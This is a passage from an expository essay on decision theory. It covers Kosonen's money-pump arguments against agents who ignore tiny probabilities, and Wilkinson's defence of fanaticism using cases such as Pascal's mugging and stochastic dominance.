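But the agent then prefers a chance of saving one life that is just above the threshold to a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below it. She also still gambles on long shots above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, she will give up any sure prize for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, so a mugger only has to be slightly more believable.

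### Selling a ticket for a penny

A trader can exploit the threshold too. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000. She owns a ticket that pays $1,500,000 if a fair coin lands heads and her number then comes up in a 1-in-750 draw. Her overall chance of winning is 1 in 1,500, so she considers the ticket worthless and sells it to the trader for a penny. If the coin lands heads, the ticket has a 1-in-750 chance of winning. It is now worth $2,000 to her, and she pays the trader $1,900 to get it back.

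This isn't a sure loss, because if the coin had landed tails, the ticket would have been worthless and she would have been a penny richer. The trader could make the loss certain by adding an ordinary bet on the coin. She would accept a bet that wins her $945 on heads and loses her $940 on tails, but she would then end up more than $939 poorer either way.

However, an agent who looks ahead won't sell the ticket. She knows that if she does, there is a 50% chance that she will spend $1,900 to buy it back.

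Foresight helps her less if the trader sells her a slightly better chance of winning. Suppose she ignores a 1-in-1,001 chance of winning $10 million but values a 1-in-1,000 chance at $10,000. If she has the first, she will pay $9,000 to swap it for the second. An agent who didn't ignore small probabilities would value the improvement at about $10. These preferences violate continuity, and Kosonen builds a money pump from them, but grants that the agent gets something for her money.

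### Kosonen's independence money pump

In another of Kosonen's schemes, the agent gets nothing for her money. Suppose she has the same threshold and owns a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if her number comes up in a 1-in-750 draw. A trader tells her that he will make two offers:

1. Before the draw, she can pay him $1,000 to leave her alone.
2. If she refuses and her number comes up, he will offer to swap her $1,000,000 for a coin toss that pays $10 million on heads and nothing on tails.

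She knows she would accept the swap, because the coin toss is worth $5 million on average. So if she refuses to pay, she has a 1-in-1,500 chance of $10 million, which she ignores. If she pays, she keeps a 1-in-750 chance of $1 million, which is worth about $1,333 to her. She therefore pays the $1,000, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

Whether or not her number comes up, she ends up with $1,000 less than if she had refused both offers. Like Lin, she pays a stranger to stay away because of what she would do if he came. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would value the chance of $10 million at about $6,667, so she would refuse to pay and would welcome the swap.

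An agent without foresight would refuse to pay the $1,000, since she already has the ticket, but the trader can exploit her by reversing the scheme. He starts with an agent who has the 1-in-1,500 chance of $10 million and offers to replace it with the 1-in-750 chance of $1,000,000 for a fee of $1,000. She pays because she considers her current chance worthless. If her number comes up, she accepts the coin toss for $10 million, so she has paid $1,000 for the prospect she started with.

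Resolute choice would also save her the $1,000, because she could plan to refuse the coin toss and stick to the plan. Kosonen objects that resolute choice leads to terrible decisions when one of the outcomes is very bad. Suppose there is a 1-in-500 chance that the agent will face a gamble with a 49% chance of killing her and a 51% chance of paying her a penny. If she doesn't face the gamble, she gets a penny anyway.

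Beforehand, she ignores her overall 0.098% chance of dying because it is below the threshold, but she counts her 0.102% chance of winning a penny. She therefore prefers planning to take the gamble over planning to decline it and get nothing. If she then faces the gamble and sticks to her plan, she accepts a 49% chance of death for a chance to win a penny. An updateless agent who ignored small probabilities would do the same. Even an agent who isn't resolute would bind herself beforehand to take the gamble if she could.

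Ahmed's self-regulation rule, which Kosonen adapts to gambles, tells agents to avoid options that will lead them to follow a plan they wouldn't have chosen directly. The rule gives no advice about the trader's first offer. If the agent accepts, she pays for a ticket she already has, and if she refuses, she ends up with a 1-in-1,500 chance that she considers worthless.

Kosonen also considers a rule against paying for anything one could keep for free. This protects the agent from the original scheme, but not if she starts with the 1-in-1,500 chance. The trader can then offer her the 1-in-750 ticket for $500 with the coin toss to follow, or for $1,000 without it. She pays $1,000, although she could have paid $500 and refused the coin toss. A rule against paying more than necessary for any plan would prevent this, but the trader can get around it by selling her a ticket with a very slightly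 different chance of winning from the cheaper one's.

The agent might reply, as Levi did for the candidate, that she could never have kept the ticket for free, because she would have accepted the coin toss. Kosonen answers that she would have accepted it because of her preferences, and a money pump tests preferences. She could also give the time-slice reply. She gives up less by doing so than other people would, because she has already rejected the independence condition that money pumps help to defend. But that reply doesn't excuse her willingness to risk death for a penny, which is alarming even if nobody takes her money.

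### Accepting recklessness

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that it is better to accept fanaticism than to accept the problems that come with capping utilities or ignoring tiny probabilities. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives on computers in the distant future. Wilkinson says funding the research is better as long as that chance isn't zero.

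Many people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites Gurmankin and Baron's finding that many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Monton objected that people live only once, so they can't repeat such gambles often enough to expect to benefit. Wilkinson thinks this objection has some force when people gamble for their own benefit, but less when they are trying to do good, because so many people make moral decisions that some of their long shots will succeed. His defence gives Pascal little reason to hand over his wallet for more happy days of his own, but more reason if the mugger promises to help orphans.

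Kosonen describes a universe where people take countless gambles and almost certainly lose them all. Satan visits one planet after another and offers to toss a biased coin. Heads will create an unimaginable number of happy planets, while tails will bring everyone on the planet 50 years of torture. The chance that the coin will ever land heads is one in a googolplex, but the prize is so large that every planet accepts, and accepts again every 50 years.

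Wilkinson's other arguments are about what people must believe if they reject fanaticism. He thinks multiplying all the values in two prospects by the same number shouldn't change which is better. A cap violates this principle. With a cap of a million lives, a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, but a 90% chance of saving two million is worse than saving one million for certain. Theories that respect the principle and still reject fanaticism must give enormous importance to tiny differences in probability, as tail discounting does.

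A cap also makes the value of saving lives today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their well-being counts towards the limit. Wilkinson's final argument applies even to theories that avoid this dependence, under which adding a known amount of past value to every outcome makes no difference.

Suppose someone would rather save one person for certain than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving an enormous number. She is also very unsure how much well-being there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and therefore how much there has been in history as a whole. Saving one person can raise the total past a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen just short, which is very unlikely. The gamble has a 1-in-1,000 chance of raising it past that level from almost anywhere below. If her uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble stochastically dominates saving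 one person, so she should prefer it. But she knows that if she learned exactly how well people had lived in the Indus Valley, she would go back to preferring the sure rescue, whatever the answer was.

Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. But Russell's proof with the two St. Petersburg gambles shows that fanatics who accept stochastic dominance have the same problem. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together rule out fanaticism, but Kosonen adds that they also imply it if one accepts the principle that known past value makes no difference. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and the principle about past value must therefore reject Negative Reflection, whether or not they are fanatics. A trader might find people in both groups to charge for withholding information, as the stranger charged Lin.
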